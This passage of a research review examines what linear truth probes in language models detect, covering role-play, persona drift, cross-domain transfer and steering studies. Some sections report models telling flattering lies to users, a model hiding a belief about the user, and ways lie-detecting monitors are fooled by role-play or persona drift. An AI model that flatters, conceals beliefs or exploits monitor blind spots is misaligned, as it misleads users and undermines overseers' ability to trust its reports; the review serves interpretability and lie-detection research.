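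Wilder notes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that some people find it almost obvious that models have beliefs, while others see the idea as a category error. Part of the disagreement is about what "belief" means. Mendozza and Søgaard connect their results to minimal functionalism, which identifies beliefs by the role they play in a system. Someone who thinks belief also requires an intention to communicate, or contact with the world beyond text, could accept all their measurements and still deny that the models believe anything.

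## The case for judgement from a standpoint

Language models learn from text written by physicists in 1880, who thought that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and by physicists today, who know that it doesn't exist. To predict what each would write, a model has to keep track of what each accepts. On the standpoint account, a truth probe detects whether the model judges a statement to be true according to the speaker, character or context that the text has set up. A judgement of plain truth is then the special case in which the text specifies no standpoint and the model uses a default.

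On the truth account, a probe's score s(φ) depends only on the statement φ, while on the standpoint account it also depends on the standpoint c, giving s(φ, c). Most probe experiments present bare statements, so they measure only s(φ, c₀), where c₀ is the default standpoint, and their results fit both accounts. A proper test has to keep the statement fixed and change the standpoint. The experiments with Alice's opinions did this, but a simple match between two words could also have produced their results.

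Context can also change a score by supplying evidence. Whatever their point of view, anyone who reads that some children are playing in water has reason to think the children are wet. A shift in score therefore supports the standpoint account only if evidence alone wouldn't explain it.

### Premises before a statement

Schouten and colleagues tested how context affects a probe by comparing its scores for a statement with and without premises before it. One of their datasets uses school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises mention the hemisphere and the season, and the statement says that one of the answers is correct.

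They listed how a consistent score should behave:

- A supporting premise should not lower the score, and a contradicting one should not raise it.
- Random characters, or a premise about something else, should leave the score unchanged.
- If the text calls a supporting premise incorrect, a score that takes the text at its word should not rise. A score based on the model's own view of the premise should ignore what the text calls it.

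Adding premises generally moved the probes' scores in the right direction. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave answers an average score of 0.50 when there were no premises, 0.78 when the premises supported the answer and 0.24 when they contradicted it.

But irrelevant text also changed the scores. For the same probe, random characters had 1.04 times the effect of the real premises, and unrelated premises had 0.90 times the effect. Training on examples that included premises cut both figures to a little over half. Random characters don't express anyone's point of view, so this result counts against the standpoint account as much as it does against the truth account.

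The result for rejected premises is more favourable. On average, the probe departed from the rule of accepting what the text says by 0.21 times the premise's normal effect, and from the rule of using the model's own view by 1.36 times that effect. The premises were mostly school science facts, so a model that relied on its own knowledge could have disregarded a text that called them incorrect. In a comparison of two versions of OLMo 7B, instruction tuning made the later layers more inclined to treat whatever the text asserts as true.

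Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of affirmed premises in Llama 2 13B towards "false" and scored the statement that followed. Scores for supported statements fell by about ten percentage points, and scores for contradicted statements rose. The model therefore uses this direction both to draw conclusions from earlier text and to give a verdict. This result is equally consistent with the standpoint account and with a model that updates its own beliefs on evidence.

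### How context turns the truth vector

Context may change the truth direction itself, as well as a statement's position along it. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma had four models support or refute the same statement, with and without a relevant passage. They subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one to get a truth vector, v, for each statement. They then compared the vector with context, v_c, to the vector without it, v_n:

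angle = arccos[ (v_c · v_n) / (|v_c| |v_n|) ]

relative size = |v_c|² / |v_n|²

If v_n is (2, 0) and v_c is (2, 2), context has turned the vector by 45 degrees and doubled this measure of its size.

The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never coincided. In Llama 3.1 8B, context increased the vector's size on seven of eight datasets. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did.

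These measures reveal less about truth than the name "truth vector" suggests. A statement's truth label determines only whether the supporting response is subtracted from the refuting one or vice versa. Reversing the label reverses both v_c and v_n, which leaves the angle and relative size unchanged, so Adarsh and colleagues would have obtained the same figures if every label had been wrong. Their results show that context changes how models represent the difference between supporting and refuting a claim, which could happen without any change in how models represent truth.

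### Keeping a character's belief apart from reality

If models judge statements from different standpoints, they need some way to select one. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for this mechanism by giving models prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and having them complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They copied activations from one prompt into another along small sets of directions, searching for sets that changed the answer.

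One set of directions, the "value slot", carries the colour. Directions trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of their full effect. The value slot therefore doesn't determine whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes or the actual colour.

A different set of directions, at the last word of the query, determines whether the model answers with the cup's real colour or the colour Anna believes it to be. Steele and colleagues call this set a router. They took activations from a prompt about someone's belief about another object, in a third colour, and inserted them into a query that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The answer changed to Anna's colour every time and never to the third colour, so the inserted activations must have carried something like "answer according to the belief" and no colour.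 When they removed the belief router from OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to 0%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

When the query was just "The cup is", the models gave the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases, as the standpoint account predicts if reality is the default. But reality also has its own router, nearly at right angles to the one for belief, and removing it cut accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. In this task, the model has to select reality as a standpoint, rather than falling back on it when it selects no other. In *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han report that directions trained only on beliefs, or only on counterfactuals, also work for other cases, such as the colour of a flower in a painting.

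This is the clearest evidence of a mechanism for "according to", but it concerns which colour a model outputs, and Steele and colleagues did not apply a truth probe. The model's only information about the cup comes from the prompt, so "reality" here means the narrator's version of events. A character who contradicts something the model learned in training is a harder test of the standpoint account.

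### Conversations that reverse the direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran such a test on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-no questions, supplied both answers in turn, and trained a probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's probe score from the right answer's, then added up the differences. This total, the margin, is positive when the right answers score higher overall and negative when the wrong answers do.

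They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative, perhaps because the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give. They therefore retrained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so it had to find a direction that marked the correct answer in both.

The retrained probe was tested on two scripted conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's margin for basic science questions stayed positive throughout, but its margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy was still 95% on general facts but had fallen from 78% to 0% on questions about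 chakras.

The selective reversal is good evidence for the standpoint account, because someone who believes in chakras can still accept that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The strongest result comes from a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, in which the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Accumulating evidence can't easily explain this, since each side's earlier arguments remain in the context while the other speaks. Science fiction stories with similar content had much less effect, so it seems to matter whether the model has been speaking in the role. Lampinen and colleagues also interpret the changes as role-play rather than as changes in what the model believes.

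The study includes few conversations, though, and the questions about consciousness have no agreed answers. The probe also reads the activation after the answer has been supplied, so the experiment can't show that the model used this direction to choose its answers.

Political roles have a related effect. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements with no role specified. They then told the models to answer as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the probes to 360 statements on contested topics, such as climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. The scores were slanted towards the assigned side. The roles also changed how other concepts were related in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between how "liberal" and how "good" a word appeared in the model's activations was 0.02 with no role and 0.75 in the liberal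 role. In the conservative role, the correlation between "conservative" and "good" was 0.79. The slanted truth scores may therefore reflect a change in what the model associates with each claim rather than a separate judgement of its truth.

### Models that play historical characters

Well-established facts provide a stricter test, because the model already has a clear belief about them that it would have to set aside. Sturgeon and colleagues used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types of people from particular periods, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared 120 false statements that the character would have accepted with 120 false statements on matched topics that the character would have rejected.

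Sturgeon and colleagues gave models these roles through prompts, biographical examples or fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains a model on a written account of the character's worldview and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they tested models with "emergent misalignment", which gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice.

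To compare models, they rescaled each probe's score s using its average scores for true and false statements, m_T and m_F:

calibrated score = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

The average false statement therefore scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also challenged the models on the false claims and checked whether the models relied on the claims when answering other questions. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

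| Training | Rise in calibrated score of falsehoods | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The small rise after role-play fine-tuning counts against the standpoint account. The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character in 98% of their answers, so they had clearly adopted the role. If the probe detected "true according to the current speaker", the falsehoods that a character such as Darwin accepted should have scored about as high as the truths he accepted. Across the 15 characters, such falsehoods scored only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for the truths.

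The larger rise after emergent misalignment fits the model-belief account better. Nobody had asked these models to play a character, and the training had changed how they responded by default. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.28 comes from a different set of falsehoods, which denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible. But the amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the rise was still smaller when Sturgeon and colleagues gave character models the same amount of training as the misaligned ones.

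Another result supports the standpoint account. Before rescaling, taking on a role lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including plain truths, but it lowered some much more than others:

| Statements | Change after role prompt | Change after role-play fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False, accepted in the character's era | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, rejected in the character's era | −1.88 | −1.67 |
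| True, accepted in the character's era | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| True and accepted in every era | −2.38 | −2.55 |

Some information about the character's standpoint must affect the scores, because the scores of falsehoods that the character accepted fell the least. There would be no reason for this difference if a role only made the probe less reliable. The effect was positive for all 15 characters with either method, but it was small. On the calibrated scale, where false and true are 1 apart, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood after fine-tuning was about 0.08 at the same layer.

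The effect is also only partly specific to the character. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave 32 biographical facts about the character to Llama, the gap was 0.88 in the units of the table. The gap was 0.67 with facts about other historical characters and 0.33 with general encyclopedia facts. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

The truth direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction for past acceptance (their cosine is −0.003). This also counts against the standpoint account, because a probe that measured acceptance from some standpoint should partly align with a probe for acceptance by Darwin. The scores of Darwin's false beliefs hardly moved when the model spoke as Darwin. This counts against the possible reply that the two directions should coincide only while the model is speaking as him, since the scores should then have risen sharply.

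It is unclear why conversations reversed the scores in one study while historical roles barely changed them in the other. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues placed the answers in the model's own turn. This difference probably isn't the main reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results from scoring the statements as the model's own words. The studies also used different models, topics and lengths of text, any of which could matter. A useful follow-up would have a model play Darwin in a long conversation and would score the same falsehoods after every turn.

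### Lie detectors and the default belief

Role-play creates a practical problem for lie detectors, because a model playing a flat-earther may state a falsehood that is sincere from the character's point of view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a lie as any answer that contradicts the ordinary assistant persona's default belief, even if the character believes the answer. It does so for safety reasons, because a user who reads a falsehood may suffer the same harm whether or not the model was in character.

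The study collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions as an assistant and as one of 15 characters, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a member of the ruling Party in George Orwell's *1984*. In the first test, all the true answers followed the assistant's prompt and all the false ones followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The second test placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt to remove this clue.

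Two further tests checked what the probes were detecting. In one, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but who may or may not say so. In the other, the true answer disobeys a formatting instruction and the false answer obeys it. For example, if the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

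| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Private false belief | Formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements outside a chat | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements within a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
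| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The study's new data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "Did you lie?" probe's failures in role-play are better explained by whether an answer obeys the prompt than by whether it is honest from the character's standpoint. After a prompt to play a flat-earther, the probe tended to score the false answer above the true one. Both explanations predict this result, because the false answer is what the character believes and also what the prompt asks for. But the probe's scores almost never matched a character's private belief, and they were nearly always higher for the answer that obeyed the formatting instruction.

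This explanation doesn't cover every case. In Gemma 4 31B, the same kind of probe was nearly perfect on the tests for private belief, obedience and likelihood, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something else about the role must have reversed its scores, possibly the character's standpoint.

The new training data fixed these failures by separating truth from obedience to instructions. It combines affirmative and negated statements with questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. On those questions, the model gives the wrong answer more than 99% of the probability, but the labels are still based on the facts. A linear probe trained on this mixture scored at least 0.90 in both role-play tests on all three models. It did worst on fictional characters, perhaps because a claim can be false in reality but true in the story.

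This probe's success rules out a strong version of the standpoint account, in which a role entirely replaces the model's usual judgement. Even when the prompt tells the model to be a flat-earther, its activations contain enough information to pick out the assistant's answer. But the fix may fail in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on deliberately reversed answers, and its scores still turned negative as the conversation went on. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used only single questions and leaves longer conversations to future research.

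### Would a default standpoint differ from a belief?

A stable default standpoint that guides a model's behaviour would be hard to distinguish from the model's own belief. Besides guiding behaviour, it would carry information about the world and could be wrong, so it would meet most of the criteria for belief.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the users of AI assistants in different ways, for example as mostly helpful to others or mostly exploitative. They applied a truth direction learned from the original model's activations for statements about cities and Spanish words. Each copy scored the claims about users in its own training documents higher than the alternatives. The training also affected decisions in a game where players could send up to $10 to a partner. The copies trained on exploitative users sent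 an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. We could describe this change as a new default standpoint or as a new belief about people, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

The descriptions differ in practice when the default standpoint is unstable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how closely three models' activations matched the usual assistant persona over many turns. The models generally stayed close to it in conversations about coding but often drifted away in those about philosophy or therapy. If a model's judgements drift too, a monitor calibrated to the assistant's standpoint may give misleading results, and the model may have no single belief for the monitor to find. A developer would then have to identify the model's standpoint before interpreting a truth score.

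They also differ when a model's consistent answers conflict with its other behaviour. Cooney and colleagues' model, for example, hides its belief about the user's gender. Its ordinary assistant persona would probably deny the belief every time, so under the definition of default belief the model doesn't know the user's gender, even though the belief still affects its translations. A probe trained to recover the assistant's usual answer could pass every role-play test and still miss this belief.

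## Is there one truth representation or several?

The accounts so far differ on what truth probes detect, but all rest on the assumption that every probe detects the same thing. A model could instead represent truth separately in each domain, with one signal for geography and another for arithmetic. "Truth" might then be a good description of what a probe detects for one kind of statement but not for another.

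*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early search for a single signal. A hyperplane is the flat boundary between a linear probe's "true" and "false" sides. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, the questions about popular misconceptions, was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. A probe trained on 41 varied datasets averaged about 70% on the same eight, which involved kinds of task missing from its training, such as summarisation. About ten examples from each training dataset were enough, so variety helped much more than quantity. The tasks therefore seem to have something in common, though the probe was still wrong about nearly a third of the answers.

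### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer more systematically in Llama 3.3 70B. They had another language model generate roughly 600 true claims, with false versions, for each of four kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes"), logical ("99 < 100") and fictional ("Peter Pan can fly"). For ethical truth, they used an existing collection of short descriptions of actions, each followed by a verdict on whether the action was wrong. They trained a logistic regression probe on each of the five kinds, using activations averaged over Llama's reply.

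Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind of truth it was trained on, and the probes also worked well on the other four kinds. The probe for definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical facts. This is evidence against a completely separate signal for each kind of truth. But on two other datasets, the same probes scored only about 0.55.

One of these datasets contains flattering lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a biography of the user (for example, a Stanford physics professor) and a different answer suggested by the user. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer, which it did 8.5% of the time. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the user suggested the model's original answer.

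In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. Since the user now expects falsehoods, the true statements count as lies.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every domain, including these two. Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions are general, even when a probe trained on one domain misses them, and that others are narrower. Jayabahu gives an example of how easily training can miss a direction. In the secret-bit task, two probes both scored perfectly when the model reported truthfully, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of trials with a rival.

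The inverted labels make "truth" an odd name for what the pooled probe detects. A probe for literal truth would rank the true statements above the false ones and get an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, whereas the pooled probe does well by ranking the false statements higher. It can't simply detect what the user expects to hear either, because that would include flattering lies. The closest single description is "doesn't mislead this listener", but the probe may combine several signals that have no common description.

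### Comparing probes by the scores they give

To explain the pattern of transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' weights with a version of the cosine that counts a direction more if the data vary more along it. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how the numbers in the test activations vary, separately and together. Suppose that w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1), so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1, the weighted cosine is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. The probes disagree only about the second number, which varies little, so they usually give similar scores.

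Activations in Llama 3.3 70B hold 8,192 numbers, but the data vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. An ordinary cosine therefore depends heavily on directions that hardly affect any score. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the close fit less surprising. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores closely match it must do well too. The measure is good for checking whether two probes agree in practice, but it doesn't explain why the model's activations make them agree.

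Low cosine similarity between probes is weak evidence for separate truth representations, because such probes can still agree on nearly every statement. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found cosine similarities below 0.5 between most of their probes for seven question-answering and mathematics tasks. Many of these probes also failed to transfer to other tasks, and a different similarity measure would not change that. Probes for three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's questions, while those for biology and mathematics worked mainly on their own subjects. All of the probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, so some may have detected the model's familiarity with a subject rather than truth.

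### Erasing directions step by step

To look for narrower directions, Ying and colleagues first removed the general ones. Removing a direction v of length 1 from an activation x leaves

x − (x · v)v

so removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions found in this way all worked across the domains. The very first was 85% accurate on logical claims and 100% accurate on a test of lies about insider trading. They went on to remove directions that worked for several domains, then trained new probes on one domain at a time. Most of these were accurate on their own domain and close to guessing on the others.

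In another experiment, they erased the information that linear probes use for one kind of truth and retrained the probes for the other kinds. Each retrained probe was still nearly perfect on its own kind of truth, but the probes now transferred to only some of the domains they had transferred to before. Some directions therefore seem to work for several domains but not all.

A direction that works on only one dataset may track an accidental cue in that dataset rather than truth. For instance, if the false claims about fiction tended to contain unusual names, a probe could use the names and would then fail on other datasets. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written claims may contain such cues. The evidence that some directions work on more datasets than others is therefore stronger than the evidence that the narrow ones represent kinds of truth.

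### Flattery before and after chat training

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model through further training. Ying and colleagues found that this training makes the model represent flattering lies less like other falsehoods. Probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. In an 8B Llama model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do.

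*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Extra training against flattery reduced it by 93% in one model and 46% in another, but probes for flattery and probes for false statements transferred to each other about as well as before. A model can therefore flatter much less without the two directions moving closer together.

Pandey also compared attention heads instead of directions. In twelve models, between 40% and 87% of the heads that responded most to false statements were also among those that responded most to a user's mistaken opinion. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81% but barely changed its factual accuracy, which went from 69% to 70%. The same parts of a model can evidently handle both kinds of falsehood even where probes transfer badly. But these heads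 can't be the model's only source of information about truth, or its factual accuracy would have fallen. They can also produce different directions for different tasks, since many of the same heads were active when a model agreed with opinions on contested questions, but the direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors.

### Harder statements, instructions and longer conversations

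*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* kept the subject the same and made the statements harder to check. One dataset contains statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. Checking them requires counting but no new kind of fact. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements about one city transferred to negations and to pairs of statements joined by "and", but not to the five-city lists. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five.

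In this model, a truth direction learned from one-step sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, carried over better to geography than to harder arithmetic. Probes trained on these sums averaged 0.96 on the simpler statements about cities but did much worse on sums with two or three steps.

Not all of these failures are evidence that the model has several representations of truth. With one form of instruction, even a probe trained on three-step sums scored only 0.59 on them. The model may not have worked out the answers, which would leave little for any probe to detect. The five-city lists are better evidence, because the score of 0.82 means that the activations do separate correct counts from incorrect ones. But Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer these questions, and the harder statements were also longer.

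Adding an instruction to the prompt also changed the directions. With the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those for bare statements, and probes trained on bare statements lost a lot of accuracy at some layers. But the question improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, to 1.00 for one-step sums and 0.96 for two-step sums. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions. A plausible reason is that the question makes the model prepare an answer, which takes much the same form whatever the subject. Probes trained with the question may then detect that upcoming answer rather than whatever the model computes when it processes a bare statement.

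Longer conversations cause a different kind of failure. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations and tested two 8B models. Probes trained on the plain statements worked well if the falsehood came at the end, but poorly if small talk followed it. Transfer improved greatly when each conversation ended with a request to consider whether it contained lies, and improved less when it ended with a request to count letters.

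These probes read only the last token, where the model may not need to represent whether an earlier sentence was true. If so, the probes fail because they read the wrong token, and the model needn't have a second representation of truth for conversations. Reading the activation at the end of the false sentence would test this.

### Which directions change the model's answers?

Ying and colleagues also added the directions to activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. Their measure was the change in

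log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

The effects are small, and the comparison put the general direction at a disadvantage. All the questions were factual, while the general direction came partly from flattering lies, whose own direction did even more harm. Directions that detect well also often steer poorly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that classified best. Ying and colleagues had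 used logistic regression, which is trained to classify. Steele and colleagues tried to make a small Qwen model switch between the colour of an object in a painting and its real colour. Hand-built directions worked no better than random ones, but a few directions found through training gave full control. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a representation.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched directly for directions that steer. They trained each direction to turn "No" into "Yes" when added to a false statement and "Yes" into "No" when removed from a true one, while leaving unrelated text almost unchanged. A "cone" contains every mixture of several such directions in which no direction has a negative amount. The cone for (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, includes (2, 1) but not (2, −1). The table shows how often the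 models' correct answers became wrong after the removal of directions from cones built from one to five directions:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

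The larger models therefore have at least five directions, all at right angles to each other, that affect these answers. One underlying direction could explain part of this, because five such directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with it. Adding any of the five would shift the activation along the underlying direction. But removing one of them would remove only a fifth of the signal, so the removal results suggest that there is more than one underlying direction.

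It is less clear that all five directions represent truth. The search rewarded directions for changing the model's answer between "Yes" and "No", so some may control the choice of word instead. Asking "Is this statement false?" would help distinguish the two. Adding a truth direction to a false statement should change the answer from "Yes" to "No", while adding a direction for the word "Yes" would leave it at "Yes".

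### What can pooling show?

The case for a general representation depends heavily on the pooled probe. But a sum of unrelated signals can classify every domain it includes, just as two unrelated signals could be mistaken for one when classifying affirmative and negated statements. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as the plain sum of seven separately trained probes.

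Testing the pooled probe on a domain left out of its training is more informative. If each domain has its own unrelated truth direction, any sum of these directions is at right angles to the new domain's direction, and the AUROC on that domain should be about 0.5. Suppose instead that the average true statement in each domain differs from the average false one by g + sᵢ, where g is a shared part of length 1 and the domain-specific parts sᵢ have length 3 and are at right angles to g and to one another. A direction learned from one domain then has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with g. Adding up the directions from nine domains gives 9g plus specific parts with a combined length of 9, which raises the cosine to 9/√162, or 0.71. In this case, pooling brings the probe closer to a direction the domains already shared.

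Tests on new domains have given mixed results. The probe that Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets is evidence for a shared component, because more varied training data improved it on unseen tasks. But when Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training, performance dropped substantially on all seven tasks. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from variety. It used the difference between a model's activations when playing deceptive and honest characters as a direction. The direction from pooled answers to ten families of questions had an average AUROC of 0.881 on five sets of lies, compared with 0.911 for the best single family.

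A direction can also succeed on new kinds of lie by picking up a mixture of cues. Another of Al Zami and colleagues' role-play directions averaged 0.899 on the five sets. On one set, which consisted mostly of false claims not to know an answer, the direction mainly followed the wording of the reply. When every reply was exactly "I do not know the answer", it scored 0.721, within the range of random directions.

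Even perfect transfer would show only that the domains share information, not that the model uses it, and information counts as a representation only if the model uses it. Researchers could test both sharing and use by learning an intervention from some domains and trying it on another. They would take pairs of true and false statements about, say, geography, arithmetic and fiction, and search for a small set of directions along which copying the activation from the true statement to the false one changes the model's verdict. They would then use the same directions, with no further training, on logical claims. If the model uses a general representation, the verdicts on logical claims should change too. If training on several domains together only combined separate signals, the verdicts shouldn't change, even though directions learned from logical claims would still work. Testing those directions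 as well would show that the method can succeed on logical claims. In half the trials, researchers should ask the model whether the statement is false, to exclude directions that only favour the word "Yes".

Marks and Tegmark ran a small version of this experiment. They used a direction learned from statements about cities to change a model's verdicts on statements about Spanish words, and the result favours a shared representation for simple facts. A harder test would involve flattering lies. Researchers could use directions learned from plain facts to mark a user's wrong answer as more clearly false. If the model then stopped agreeing with the user, it would be using the same representation in both cases, even if probes transfer badly between them.

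## When is changing the description justified?

When truth probes have failed on negated statements, flattering lies and long conversations, researchers have often proposed that the probes detect something other than truth. A description chosen after these failures will fit them even if it is wrong, because the researchers who chose it already knew what it had to explain. Biologists have faced the same problem, but they have sometimes learned a great deal by redescribing what they were trying to explain.

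### Assigning functions to parts

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how scientists explain complex systems such as cells and brains. Scientists usually begin by dividing what a system does into simpler functions (decomposition) and assigning each function to a part (localization). In the simplest case, they attribute a whole ability to one part, as when nineteenth-century researchers assigned vision to the rear of the brain. The opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, treats these methods as shortcuts that simplify a problem by making assumptions about the system. When the assumptions are wrong, the shortcuts fail in systematic ways, so the failures can be as informative as the successes.

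The claim that a model has a truth direction is a localization of this simple kind. It assigns the function of judging whether a statement is true to a direction in the model's activations. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), which applies Bechtel and Richardson's ideas to neural networks, notes that researchers who localize a function must show that something in the system really performs it. This is difficult in a language model because a network's obvious parts, such as neurons and attention heads, often don't match meaningful functions, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out.

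A localization can fail because researchers chose the wrong part or the wrong level of detail, or because the parts depend on one another so heavily that none has a function of its own. It can also fail because researchers misdescribed what the system does. Bechtel and Richardson call correcting that description "reconstituting the phenomenon", and their example comes from genetics.

### From eye colour to enzymes

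Early geneticists matched genes to visible traits. For example, they could reasonably describe vermilion as a gene for eye colour, because a mutation in it turns a fruit fly's dull red eyes bright red. But many other genes also affect eye colour, and the colour alone gave little clue to what any of them did.

In the mid-1930s, George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi looked for the steps between gene and trait. They transplanted eye-forming tissue from one fly larva to another. Some larvae had the vermilion mutation, and others had the cinnabar mutation. Both mutations prevent flies from making the brown pigment found in normal eyes.

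| Transplanted eye | Host | Colour the eye developed |
|---|---|---|
| Vermilion | Normal | Normal |
| Cinnabar | Normal | Normal |
| Vermilion | Cinnabar | Normal |
| Cinnabar | Vermilion | Bright red |

The last two rows show that the genes act in sequence. A cinnabar host can make a first substance, which a vermilion eye can turn into a second one and then into pigment. A vermilion host can't make the first substance, so it can't supply anything a cinnabar eye can use. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Beadle, this suggested that development might consist of a series of chemical reactions controlled by genes. But identifying the two substances took five years. In The Scientist's *Fifty Years of Biochemical Genetics*, Joshua Lederberg describes the years of work on the chemistry of visible traits as frustrating.

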